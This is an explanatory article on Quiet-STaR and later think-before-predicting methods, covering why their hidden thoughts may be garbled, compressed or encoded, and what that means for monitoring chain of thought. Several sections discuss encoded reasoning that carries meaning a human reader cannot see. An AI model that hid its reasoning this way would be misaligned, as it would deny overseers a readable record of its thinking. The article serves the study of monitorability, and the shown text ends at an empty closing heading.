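# Unreadable thoughts in Quiet-STaR and later models trained to think before predicting text

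## Why might a thought trained only to predict text be unreadable?

A language model is a program that takes the tokens of a document so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are short pieces of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To generate text, a computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the document and runs the model again on the longer text. Nearly all large language models do this with a type of neural network called a transformer (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

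Since 2024, several research groups have trained models to write a short passage, called a thought or rationale, before they predict the next piece of a document. The thought is not part of the document. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce a thought after every token of ordinary web text. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) used a related method on other models. In both cases, the training rewards a thought only for improving the prediction of the real text that follows, not for being understandable to a person.

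### What the reward measures

A model first goes through pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behavior, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of mostly human-written text. Each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. This log-probability is zero when the model gave the true token a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls. For example, ln(0.25) is about −1.39 and ln(0.10) is about −2.30. Log-probabilities add up along a passage, so a prediction several tokens long can be scored by their sum. Their average with the sign reversed is the cross-entropy, which pretraining reduces.

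Models often do better on mathematics problems and similar tasks when they generate intermediate steps before answering, a practice known as chain of thought. Quiet-STaR and RLP apply this practice to plain documents, where there is no question to answer and the model instead predicts what the author wrote next.

Web pages don't include examples of correct thoughts for the model to copy, so researchers use reinforcement learning instead. At a given point in a document, the model samples several thoughts. The training program scores each one by how well the model then predicts the true text, and compares that score with the group's average. It then changes the parameters to make the tokens of thoughts that scored above average more probable in that context. The score applies to the whole thought, so if a twelve-token thought scores well because of two of its tokens, all twelve become a little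 more likely.

In RLP the reward is the log-probability of the true next token with the thought, minus its log-probability without the thought. Suppose the true token has probability 0.10 when the model predicts it directly. A fluent thought raises this to 0.25, and so does a garbled one. Each thought earns

ln(0.25 / 0.10) = 0.92.

If the model samples two more thoughts at the same point and neither changes the prediction, those two get a reward of 0. The group average is 0.46, and the fluent and garbled thoughts are above it by the same amount, so the update raises the probability of both. Quiet-STaR computes its reward slightly differently, but that reward also depends only on the prediction. Both are likelihood rewards. A match reward, which is 1 when the model's stated guess agrees with the true text and 0 otherwise, also doesn't depend on the wording before the guess. Hatamizadeh and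 colleagues describe reinforcement pre-training, another method from 2025, as using this kind of binary reward. Likelihood rewards and match rewards are both predictive rewards.

### How a thought can improve a prediction

It is not obvious that a thought should help at all. The model samples it from the preceding text without seeing what follows, so its contents come from the context, the model's parameters or chance. By the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, computing on data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. An ideal predictor, one that already extracted everything the context reveals about the next token, would give the same probabilities with or without a thought, and every thought would receive zero reward. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that their objective offers in principle "no advantage over an optimal language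 model".

A thought that guesses at random makes predictions worse on average. Suppose two continuations are equally likely and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.5. If a thought picks one at random, raising its probability to 0.9 and lowering the other's to 0.1, a right guess changes the log-likelihood by ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and a wrong one by ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, for an average of about −0.51. To help, a thought has to improve the model's estimate of which continuation is likely, and without new data, only further computation can do that.

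Thinking before predicting can help real models because their computation is limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted message, since an unlimited computer could break the code, but the decrypted message is far more useful to anyone with ordinary computing power. The paper defines usable information as the improvement in prediction available to a restricted set of predictors, and shows that computation can increase it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) likewise concludes that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power.

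*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives a simple example of a model trained on Wikipedia and asked about the climate of France's capital. Pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can combine two associations it has learned well instead of relying on one it has rarely seen. The paper proves that, for a chain of variables where the training data only show neighbors together, estimating the target through the intermediate variables is less biased than estimating it directly. In experiments with transformers trained on artificial data, intermediate steps helped only when the data had this local structure. On this account, the gain depends on the meaning of the intermediate tokens, such as "Paris" in the example.

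A thought may also be unreadable because the transformer uses its tokens as working memory. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and within one pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A generated token is fed back in at the first layer, so it can carry information into the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore describe chain of thought as working memory, and argue that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that intermediate tokens extend what an idealized transformer can compute, by an amount that depends heavily on how many it generates. In the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, a number of tokens that grows with the logarithm of the input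 length adds little, while a polynomial number is enough for every problem solvable in polynomial time. These theorems concern long computations, and the thoughts in Quiet-STaR are short (16 tokens in one set of runs), so the theorems show more about what is possible than about what a typical thought achieves. But the proofs use the generated tokens to record the history of a simulated machine, and such a record need not look like English.

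The words in a thought may not even need to record anything. *Filler tokens* are tokens with no content, such as rows of dots or a counting sequence. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that large models can do useful multi-step reasoning while they process filler, holding the intermediate values in their internal activations at those positions. Each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute, whatever the token is. A thought can therefore help through its words, the extra computation, or both, and the reward does not depend on which.

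### Ways a thought can fail a reader

A thought is legible if a person who knows the context can follow it. Suppose the document so far is "Paris lies on the river" and the next word is "Seine". The thoughts below are invented examples.

| Kind of thought | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legible reasoning | Text that bears on the prediction and can be followed | "The main river through Paris is the Seine." |
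| Garbled | Broken language | "of -- 1 which river, the is so Par flows to" |
| Repetitive | Text that loops | "the river the river the river the river" |
| Off-topic | Fluent text unrelated to the context | "Grease the tin before you add the flour." |
| Near-continuation | A guess at the coming text, without reasoning about it | "Seine, which divides the city into" |

Unlike the other kinds, near-continuations are readable. Zelikman and colleagues use the term for thoughts that resemble the target text. They need their own category because a reader looking for reasoning finds only a draft of the next few words. The other kinds overlap, since a thought can start on topic and end in a loop. A thought cut off mid-sentence at a fixed length may also look broken even if its language is sound up to that point.

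The number of thoughts counted as unreadable depends on how a study defines the term. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade legibility from 0, for gibberish or text in a different language from the prompt, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Under their definition, reasoning can be confused, wrong or uninformative and still be legible. The sentence about the cake tin would score well on this scale. A study that measured only this kind of legibility would detect garbled thoughts but miss most off-topic ones.

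### Noise, compression or encoding

When a thought is unreadable and the model nevertheless predicts better after it, there are three main ways to explain the words.

If the unreadable words are noise, they don't help the prediction. The thought as a whole may still help, through the extra computation or a few sensible tokens among the rest. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) compares such words to the red socks an athlete happened to wear during a winning streak and keeps wearing. The comparison fits because reinforcement learning reinforces a stray repetition along with the useful step before it, which makes the repetition more likely to recur.

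The compression reading is that the thought is shortened reasoning whose words keep roughly their ordinary meaning. "Par. riv = Seine" would be a mild example. A patient reader who knew the subject could expand such a thought into sentences.

One possible explanation is that the thought is encoded, so its tokens carry information the model uses but don't have their ordinary meaning. If "copper lid" had come to signal that the name of a French river comes next, the thought would look off-topic or garbled to a person but still affect the prediction. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) defines encoded reasoning as progress toward an answer that depends on conventions beyond the normal meaning of the text. This definition also covers codes hidden in fluent prose, for instance in the punctuation.

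Each reading implies a different result when an experimenter edits the thought. If the words are noise, replacing them with unrelated text of the same length should hardly affect the model's predictions. If they are compressed reasoning, rewriting them in full sentences should preserve the benefit. If they are a code, a rewrite that keeps their ordinary meaning should remove the benefit. Liu and colleagues built measures on both kinds of edit, replacement and rewriting. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay pointed out that the results can be hard to interpret, because a model may also predict worse when the edited text is unlike the text it was trained on. More than one reading may also apply to the same thought, since some of its tokens may be abbreviations and others noise.

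Whether unreadable thoughts are noise or contain compressed or encoded information matters to anyone who wants to oversee a model by reading them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes a chain of thought that lacks the relevant information from one that contains it in a form people cannot easily understand. Compressed or encoded thoughts are the second kind, and better tools might recover their content, but noise has no content to recover.

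Legibility is also separate from faithfulness, which is whether a thought reflects the computation that produced the prediction. The thought "The main river through Paris is the Seine" is easy to read, but it would be unfaithful if the network predicted "Seine" from the phrase "lies on the river" without using the thought. A string in a private code could be faithful but illegible. Zelikman and colleagues write that it is impossible to know whether the reasoning their model expresses matches its internal processing. Emmons and colleagues say they measure legibility because nobody can yet interpret a network's internal computation well enough to check faithfulness directly.

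### What pulls thoughts toward ordinary language

Fluent thoughts tend to stay more common than garbled ones even when the reward favors neither. The model that writes the thoughts has already learned to write like people, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model samples. If 99 thoughts in 100 start out fluent and both kinds help prediction equally often, nearly all the reinforcement goes to fluent ones. Zelikman and colleagues argue that although nothing in Quiet-STaR explicitly favors interpretable thoughts, they are "likely to be at least partially understandable" because they come from a transformer trained on language. Korbak and colleagues call this tendency a natural language prior.

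The network that writes the thought also has to use it. It learned how words relate from human text, so a plain statement about the Seine should at first be easier for it to use than an arbitrary code. A code helps it predict text only once it has learned both to write the code and to respond to it.

Small updates help keep the model near its starting point. Quiet-STaR sets its learning rate, which scales each parameter change, to one millionth. RLP clips its updates, which removes the incentive to move a thought token's probability far from its previous value in a single step. Neither measure limits how far the model can move over a whole training run, since many small steps in one direction add up. Unlike RLP, Quiet-STaR also keeps training the model on ordinary next-token prediction, which ties it to human text.

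Korbak and colleagues warn that models' tendency to reason in readable language could weaken as developers devote more computing power to reinforcement learning that scores only outcomes. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, which were trained with rewards for correct answers, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning and then gave a coherent final response. How often this happens is less certain. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a repeat of the R1 experiment with the same code but a different company running the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original.

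## How does Quiet-STaR train its thoughts?

Zelikman and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They trained it further on OpenWebMath, a collection of mostly technical web pages, and in other runs on C4, a more general collection. The training program takes a random span of 256 tokens from each page and processes eight spans per step. For each span, it generates thoughts, combines the predictions made with and without them, and updates the model.

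### Writing a thought after every token

The model writes one or more thoughts after every token in the span. Each thought sits between a start marker and an end marker, which are special tokens with trainable embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network). Quiet-STaR starts both embeddings as copies of the em dash's embedding, because writers often use a dash to mark a pause or a thought. At the start of training, the model therefore treats a thought much like the words after a dash, which are usually an aside or the rest of the sentence. Quiet-STaR also gives the markers' gradients a hundred times the usual weight so that their embeddings change faster.

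Writing the thoughts one at a time would be slow, since a span of 256 tokens with a 12-token thought after each would take 3,072 runs of the network. Quiet-STaR needs about 12, because a transformer predicts the next token at every position in a text at once. Quiet-STaR gives a hypothetical example in which the model reads a beginning-of-document marker followed by "the cat sat" and outputs "yes orange saw down". Each word continues a different beginning of the text, so "orange" follows "the" and "down" follows "the cat sat". The method treats each word as the first token of a separate thought and extends all the thoughts by one token per run.

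An attention mask lets each thought token use only the document up to the point where the thought begins and the earlier tokens of the same thought. It blocks access to thoughts at other positions, so a thought can't continue reasoning that began in an earlier one.

The researchers choose the thought length before training. Zelikman and colleagues used 16 tokens for their C4 run and 12 for the baseline in several comparisons. The public release, *quietstar-8-ahead*, uses 8. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), which builds on Quiet-STaR, labels each setup by the number of thought tokens and the number of true tokens the model predicts afterward, so the 12-token baseline with four tokens ahead would be "12-4".

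### Combining the two predictions

Thoughts initially make predictions worse, because the model was not trained on text interrupted by them. To ease the transition, Zelikman and colleagues added a mixing head, a small three-layer network that sets how much weight to give the prediction made after a thought relative to the one made without it. The network computes this weight, a single number, from the model's internal states at the original text token and at the thought's end marker. The program then uses the weight to average the two predictions' scores before converting them into probabilities.

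In *modeling quietstar*, a copy of the training code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the last layer of the mixing head starts at zero, so thoughts have no influence on the mixed prediction until training changes the head. The head acts only after the model finishes a thought, so the model writes thoughts even where they will have almost no effect.

### Scoring a thought

The reward covers several of the true tokens that follow a thought. This is meant to make it depend less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of what comes next. Quiet-STaR uses teacher forcing, which means the program places the true text after the end marker and records the probability the model gives to each token, given the true tokens before it.

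For each thought, the reward is

r = ln p − ln p̄,

where p is the probability that the mixed prediction gives to the true tokens after that thought, and p̄ is the average of this probability over all the thoughts at the same position.

Suppose the model writes two thoughts at one position and the reward covers two tokens. After thought A, the model gives the true tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, or 0.20 together. After thought B, it gives them 0.25 and 0.2, or 0.05 together. The average is 0.125, so the rewards are

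A: ln(0.20 / 0.125) = 0.47

B: ln(0.05 / 0.125) = −0.92.

The program then discards the negative reward. Zelikman and colleagues found that this made training more stable, though they note that it may introduce some bias.

The formula doesn't include the probability the model would have given the text with no thought at all. If that probability was 0.30, both thoughts made the prediction worse, and A still gets a reward of 0.47 because it lowered the probability less than B did. A positive reward therefore shows that a thought did better than the other thoughts, but not necessarily better than no thought. Quiet-STaR also tried comparing each thought directly with no thought, as RLP later did. This worked well, but comparing several thoughts with each other gave somewhat better benchmark scores. Most of the advantage came from having a second thought, and a third or fourth added little.

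The Hugging Face code instead averages the log-probabilities, which gives A and B rewards of 0.69 and −0.69. With two thoughts, both methods reward the same one, but with three or more the results can differ. If three thoughts give the text probabilities of 0.50, 0.12 and 0.01, the published formula compares each with their average, 0.21, and rewards only the first. The code in effect compares each with 0.084 and rewards the first two.

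### Updating the model

The program uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the log-probability of the thought, multiplies this by the reward, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes the thought more likely. In the example, thought A becomes more likely in that context, with a step proportional to 0.47. Thought B produces no update of its own, and becomes less likely only if raising the probability of A and similar thoughts lowers B's. Training therefore doesn't directly penalize a garbled thought that harms the prediction.

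Zelikman and colleagues add a second term to each update, an ordinary likelihood loss on the mixed prediction. This loss trains the mixing head and teaches the language model to predict the true text both with and without a thought. REINFORCE and the likelihood loss act on the same parameters, but REINFORCE changes which thoughts the model writes, while the likelihood loss changes how the model uses them.

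The likelihood loss can also make thoughts more useful without changing their words. In the Hugging Face code, its gradient passes through the network's internal activations at each thought token, though not through the choice of token. Training can therefore improve what the network computes as it processes a thought. This is one way the noise reading could be true.

### Choices that affect readability

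Besides the lack of any reward for readability, several choices in the design influence what a reader sees.

Quiet-STaR generates a thought after every token, including tokens that end partway through a word, so many thoughts start in the middle of a phrase. Thoughts also have a fixed length. Zelikman and colleagues list the lack of a learned stopping point as a limitation, and the Hugging Face code prevents the model from generating the end marker itself. A thought of 12 tokens holds about nine English words, so many thoughts end mid-sentence. If the useful part of a thought takes only four tokens, the model still has to write eight more, and these are rewarded along with the useful ones.

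The effect of training on a thought also depends on the thought's position in the text. Zelikman and colleagues conjecture that further thinking has little or no effect on most chunks of online text. Where competing thoughts all lead to nearly the same prediction, their rewards are close to zero, so training hardly affects their wording directly. A sample of thoughts from random positions would therefore include many that the reward did little to shape, and would differ from the much smaller group of thoughts that helped most.

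The method for choosing tokens also affects how thoughts look. During training, the program samples at temperature 1, which means that it draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so unlikely tokens occasionally appear. If 3% of the probability at each step belongs to tokens that would look wrong to a reader, about 31% of 12-token thoughts will contain at least one. The paper's evaluation used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This avoids stray tokens but is prone to repetition. The same model can therefore produce thoughts that look quite different in training and in evaluation. The inference function in *modeling quietstar* adds random noise to the scores before it picks each token, which is equivalent to sampling at temperature 1, so its users would see sampled thoughts, unlike the greedy ones in the paper's evaluation.

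The temperature settings probably also push thoughts toward text the model already assigns high probability. The program samples thoughts at temperature 1 but computes the REINFORCE update at temperature 3, which flattens the probabilities. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and gives one a probability of 0.90. That token appears in 90% of the samples, but the update treats its probability as about 0.68. Because the program discards negative rewards, the remaining updates make this token more likely on balance, even when it has no effect on the prediction. This favors common wording over strange wording, but it could also favor loops, since a repeated phrase often becomes more probable with each repetition.

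Quiet-STaR trains the base version of Mistral 7B, which continues whatever text it receives, and gives it no instruction to reason and no example of a good thought. The Hugging Face code contains an option to begin each thought with "(Let's think step by step", but the option is switched off. At the start of training, a natural thing for such a model to write after a dash-like marker is a near-continuation, or a guess at the rest of the sentence.

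Zelikman and colleagues found that, with 12-token thoughts, rewarding the prediction of more than two tokens ahead did not further improve benchmark results, but the thoughts "appeared more coherent" to them. This may be because a fragment can be enough to hint at a single word, while a thought has to relate to the content of a longer passage to help predict it. They gave no count or rating to support their impression, and wrote that future work needs more specific evaluations of the quality of the generated text.

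Training is short, which limits how far the thoughts could drift from ordinary language. The Hugging Face code stops a run after about 100 steps. Each step uses eight spans of 256 tokens, so a run covers roughly 205,000 tokens of web text. The optimizer typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step. The learning rate is one millionth, so most parameters would move by about 0.0001 or less over the run. Small changes across billions of parameters can still alter a model's output, but a run this short leaves little opportunity for an elaborate private code to develop.

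### Why the authors kept thoughts close to ordinary language

Zelikman and colleagues had trouble getting the model to learn from its thoughts. They mainly attribute this to the fact that a thought's usefulness depends on how the rest of the model uses it to make a prediction, which the model learns from the thoughts it happens to write. Early in training those thoughts are of little use, so training does little to make the model rely on them. Until it does rely on them, better thoughts earn hardly any reward.

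Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and without a thought the model gives the true one a probability of 0.20. Before mixing, its prediction would be 0.80 after a useful thought and still 0.20 after a useless one. The reward for the useful thought then depends strongly on the weight that the mixing head gives to predictions made after a thought.

| Weight on the prediction after a thought | Mixed probability, useful thought | Mixed probability, useless thought | Reward for the useful thought |
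|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The thought is equally good in every row, but it earns no reward when the weight is zero. Quiet-STaR notes that this would be true even of a thought that allowed a perfect prediction. Since the weight changes during training, the same thought can earn different rewards at different times.

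This also made some standard remedies less useful. Many reinforcement-learning methods learn to estimate the future reward from each situation, but here the rewards shift as the mixing head changes, and early attempts with such methods were not promising. Quiet-STaR also tried the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which lets a gradient pass through the choice of each token so that the prediction error can directly adjust the thought, but the gradient faded over many consecutive tokens.

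Quiet-STaR then tests training without the mixing head, using only the prediction made after the thought. The model "quickly learned to simply ignore the thoughts" and showed no improvement on other tasks. This is probably because thoughts made predictions worse at first, and the fastest way to reduce the loss was to ignore them. Once the model did so, good and bad thoughts led to the same prediction, so none earned a reward. The mixing head lets the model start with almost no influence from its thoughts and increase that influence where they help.

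Another experiment gave the model separate output layers, or heads, for thinking and for talking. Normally a single layer converts the network's internal state into scores for the next token, whether that token belongs to a thought or to the document. With separate heads, the model could have learned to write thoughts differently from how it predicts text. Quiet-STaR tested both simple linear layers and larger networks as heads, initialized so that they left the model's output unchanged at first. In every case, training was too unstable for the model to learn.

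Quiet-STaR reports that training was generally less stable the more complex the path from the language model's output to the prediction. The final design therefore removes or minimizes anything that could transform that output. It uses the same layer to write thoughts and to predict the document, and the mixing head can only adjust the balance between two predictions. When training begins, the model can already write ordinary text and make use of it, so it doesn't have to learn either skill from scratch.

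Zelikman and colleagues thus kept thoughts close to ordinary language to make training stable, and any gain in readability was a by-product. The shared output layer doesn't stop thoughts from changing, since it can produce any sequence of tokens. In principle, the same joint learning could create a code. If an odd phrase came before a certain kind of text, the likelihood loss could teach the model to use the phrase as a signal, and REINFORCE could then make the phrase more common. In discussing why benchmark performance eventually declined in several runs, Zelikman and colleagues similarly suggest that the roles of the thought tokens "may change over time".

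The failed experiments suggest that such a code would be hard to learn from scratch under these conditions, because the model struggled to learn a new way of writing thoughts and a new way of using them at the same time. But Quiet-STaR describes these failures in a few sentences, without training curves or the number of runs, and tests only one 7-billion-parameter model. A longer run or a larger model might give different results.

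## What did Quiet-STaR's thoughts look like, and how many were garbled?

No one has published a count of Quiet-STaR's garbled thoughts. Zelikman and colleagues printed three thoughts in their paper, and others who later examined the method reported general impressions or a few examples. A training run of about 100 steps produces more than 200,000 thoughts, even at one per position, so the printed ones are a tiny fraction of the total.

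### The three printed thoughts

The longest printed thought comes from a chemistry page about magnesium reacting with nitrogen. After the words "magnesium nitride can be", the model writes "1 --, so the equation of the reaction that forms magnesium nitride is", followed by an unfinished formula, Mg + N₂ →. In the original text, the sentence continues "formed by heating the metal".

Only the opening is garbled. "1 --," doesn't continue the sentence or refer to anything on the page. The dash may come from the start marker, whose embedding began as a copy of a dash's, but Zelikman and colleagues don't discuss it. The rest is ordinary textbook English, and the formula probably stops at the arrow because the thought reached its fixed length. This thought is roughly 25 tokens long, which is longer than the 12-token and 16-token thoughts in the runs the paper describes in most detail, and the authors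 don't say which run produced it.

Zelikman and colleagues think the thought helped because recalling that the reaction starts with magnesium made it easier to predict that the procedure starts with heating magnesium. This is plausible, although both ingredients already appeared on the page. A simpler explanation is that the thought contains the word "forms" and the next word of the document is "formed". Repeating the verb just before the prediction could raise its probability without any chemistry. Recalling the ingredients should also help with predicting "heating" and "metal", so token-by-token probabilities might separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't give them for this example.

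In the set-theory example, the thought nearly continues the text, which is about proving two sets A and B equal by showing that A is contained in B and that B is contained in A. After "The first of these tends to", the model writes "in some sense - to be the more difficult". The document continues "trickiest for students". The thought has an extra "to" and a stray hyphen, but its meaning is clear. It doesn't explain why one half of the proof would be harder. It probably helped because "more difficult" and "trickiest" mean nearly the same thing. Zelikman and colleagues write that in some cases the most useful thoughts appear to be near-continuations like this one, a tendency that later critics held against the method.

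The document in this example reads "tends to trickiest", apparently missing the words "be the". Either the web page contains the mistake or the words were lost when the example was put into the paper. The start marker is also spelled differently than in the magnesium example, which suggests that someone copied or edited the text by hand. Some of the small errors in the printed thoughts may therefore not come from the model.

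The last example comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The question is about talking to the same person about the same thing again and again. Partway through the question, the model starts to write answer options in its thought. It writes "(a) a one-to-one correlation" and then "(b) a one-to", where the thought ends. The question actually continues "something someone can what?"

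The thought is recognizably formatted like an exam question, and the guess that options would follow is reasonable for a multiple-choice test. But the content fits the question badly. "One-to-one correlation" sounds like mathematics, and the model may have produced it because the question describes one person talking to another. Option (b) also begins by repeating option (a). There is little sign that this thought helped predict the next words, and Zelikman and colleagues note that the model didn't use it to predict the final answer. They chose the magnesium and set-theory thoughts as examples that helped, but don't claim that this one did.

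The magnesium example shows that a thought can contain garbled text and still come before a better prediction. It doesn't show how common garbling is, because the authors looked for examples among the helpful thoughts, which are a minority. Across their evaluation data, thoughts left the log-probability of most tokens unaffected and substantially improved it for a small fraction of difficult ones. In a page of trigonometry, thoughts made some tokens easier to predict and others harder.

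Suppose that 5% of thoughts help noticeably, and that 40% of the helpful thoughts are garbled but 80% of the rest are. The overall rate is then

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.78.

With these invented numbers, a reader would find most of the helpful thoughts readable but nearly four in five garbled in a random sample of all thoughts. The paper's examples and a much less favorable outside report could both be accurate for the same reason.

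### What the authors concluded

Zelikman and colleagues make modest claims about readability. They expect thoughts to be partly understandable even though no training term pushes the model toward readable wording, and their conclusion calls the rationales "qualitatively meaningful". Neither statement is a measurement. They also don't claim that the thoughts contain a code, and they report no test for one.

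Quiet-STaR is more cautious in its ethics statement. Besides the problem of faithfulness, it warns that nothing prevents the model from adopting harmful or biased reasoning if that reasoning is useful. It also leaves open what the rationales are good for beyond helping the model predict text.

Quiet-STaR compares readability between training setups only once, remarking that thoughts seemed more coherent when the reward covered more future tokens. Predicting more than one token ahead also raised accuracy, by 0.3 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and by 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA, but this gain stopped at two tokens. If the thoughts kept becoming more coherent beyond two tokens, readability improved while accuracy stayed the same, and a benchmark score can't replace reading the thoughts. But the authors don't mention a blind comparison, so they may have known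 which setup produced each thought, and they had reason to expect a longer target to produce more meaningful ones.

### Hidden thoughts and visible answers

The paper also includes longer passages of reasoning that are easy to confuse with thoughts. In one appendix, models answer a GSM8K question about Janet, who sells duck eggs, after the prompt "Let's think step by step." The steps they write are part of the visible answer. The Quiet-STaR model also generates hidden thoughts while writing them, but the appendix doesn't show those thoughts.

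Zelikman and colleagues print five answers, sampled at temperature 1, from each of three models: the base version of Mistral 7B, their best Quiet-STaR model, and a Mistral model trained on OpenWebMath for the same number of steps. Four of the five Quiet-STaR answers reach the correct total of $18, compared with one of five for each of the other models. The Quiet-STaR answers are mostly short, plain sentences. One takes four sensible steps, then states six times that the number of eggs sold is 16 − 3 − 4 and stops without doing the subtraction.

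This loop is in a visible answer, so it doesn't belong in a count of hidden thoughts. The clear answers don't show that the hidden thoughts were clear either. On a sample of 128 GSM8K problems, adding hidden thoughts raised the accuracy of a majority vote over eight visible answers from 40.6% to 47.7%, or nine more problems, but either readable or garbled thoughts could have contributed to that gain.

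The model trained on OpenWebMath without thoughts gives the most confused answer, which includes an invented classroom conversation, a stray remark about weight loss and muddled numbers. A 7-billion-parameter model can evidently produce incoherent text at this temperature even without being trained to write thoughts. A count of garbled thoughts would have to allow for incoherence that has nothing to do with that training.

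### What outside readers saw

The least favorable description comes from a GitHub user, wassname, in *I had a play with Quiet-STaR*. wassname was curious about "private thoughts" that nobody had tuned to human preferences, and examined the model that Zelikman and colleagues had released. wassname wrote that the content "mostly is garbled, or unrelated like regular CoT" (chain of thought), with an occasional "glimpse of duplicity".

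People often shorten this to "mostly garbled", but the original wording covers both garbled and unrelated thoughts. A few lines later, wassname writes that the thoughts are "sometimes garbled" and calls this normal for a small model with 7 billion parameters. Both statements can be true if garbled thoughts were fairly common and unrelated ones made up the rest of the majority. The user doesn't say in the README (the code's introductory page) how many thoughts they read, which texts the thoughts came from or what counted as garbled.

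Thoughts from the released model also look worse than the paper's examples because they are shorter. According to the README, the model's eight thought tokens include the start and end markers, which leaves six tokens, or four to five English words, for the thought itself. Cut to six tokens, the magnesium thought would be roughly "1 --, so the". Most readers would call that garbled, although the full thought is mostly clear.

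The same README gives another possible source of strange output. Training doesn't teach the model to avoid generating the start and end markers, so they can appear in the middle of the text unless the user blocks them.

Base Mistral's five answers to the duck-egg question contain wrong arithmetic and some broken equations, but most of their sentences are grammatical. So if most of the released model's thoughts really were broken English, its small size can be only part of the reason. The thoughts' short length, random sampling and training might all contribute, and one reader's impression isn't enough to separate their effects.

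The remark about duplicity is harder to assess because the README gives no example. wassname also noticed that some thoughts contradict each other. This can happen without any hidden motive, because the model samples each thought separately, without access to the others. If the text leaves it unclear whether a character is honest, the model could write "he is lying" at one position and "he is telling the truth" at the next. A reader looking for private opinions might mistake the difference for concealment.

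*Fast Quiet-STaR* provides the only other printed examples. Its researchers trained their own Quiet-STaR model from Mistral 7B, with eight thought tokens and a reward covering the next four tokens. They showed its thoughts at three positions in a GSM8K problem, which says that a robe takes two bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber and asks for the total number of bolts, which is 3.

| Text just before the thought | Quiet-STaR | Fast Quiet-STaR |
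|---|---|---|
| "half" | "1 1" | "1/2." |
| "fiber" | "1 1/" | "1 bolt. How" |
| "Answer:" | "Q: The" | "2 + 1" |

The researchers call the Quiet-STaR thoughts "relatively unstructured" and take them as a sign that the model had not fully learned to think like this. None of the thoughts contains a sentence, but some relate to the problem. The robe needs one bolt of white fiber, so the digit 1 is relevant after "half" and "fiber". It could also be the start of a fraction, or a common digit that means nothing. "Q: The" looks like the start of a new question. That would be a reasonable guess at what follows a completed exercise, but it doesn't help answer this one.

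These thoughts also look shorter than their nominal length, perhaps because spaces and line breaks use up tokens without being visible. The researchers chose these positions as the most informative for the final prediction and used the examples to show the advantage of their own method, so the sample is neither random nor neutral. This Quiet-STaR model still scored 7.2% on GSM8K, against 4.9% for the original Mistral. The comparison doesn't show that the thoughts caused the gain, because the model had also been trained further on OpenWebMath.

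Another unfavorable comparison comes from *RATIONALYST*, in which Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write short rationales that guide a second model through a problem. On problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, they found their rationales easier for people to understand than Quiet-STaR's. They print an example of their own but don't give ratings or say how many rationales they compared.

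Jiang and colleagues blame Quiet-STaR's reward, which they suggest might produce shortcuts that people find unintuitive. They describe it as rewarding the accuracy of the final prediction, but it actually rewards the probability of the text that follows. Their own method uses a similar test. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, to write rationales for web text, and kept only those that made the following text easier to predict. In the largest group of web pages, 2.9% of the rationales passed. Jiang and colleagues found the rationales they kept readable enough to prefer them, so selecting text for its predictive value doesn't by itself make it unreadable.

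Several other differences could explain the result. Their model received instructions and worked examples, could write whole sentences, and wrote at the ends of sentences instead of after every token. They also filtered its rationales and trained by imitation on those that passed, whereas Quiet-STaR repeatedly reinforces whatever wording happened to improve its predictions. A fair comparison would have to change one of these at a time.

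Xu, Shen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim with less evidence in *TOW*, short for "thoughts of words". They had GPT-4o explain what the next word should be, without seeing that word, and trained smaller models on documents containing the explanations. When discussing earlier work, including Quiet-STaR, they describe TOW's thoughts as "more meaningful and high-quality". They don't report inspecting Quiet-STaR's thoughts, so this claim doesn't help estimate how many were garbled.

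Xu and colleagues found that thoughts can become repetitive even without a predictive reward. The smaller models learned by imitating readable explanations, yet human reviewers found identical thoughts recurring within an answer. They note that some of this repetition reinforced key points, while in other cases it replaced a useful connection between ideas.

An independent version of the Quiet-STaR code, *quiet star*, can train a much smaller Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Its README covers speed and testing but not what the model's thoughts look like.

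### How to count garbled thoughts

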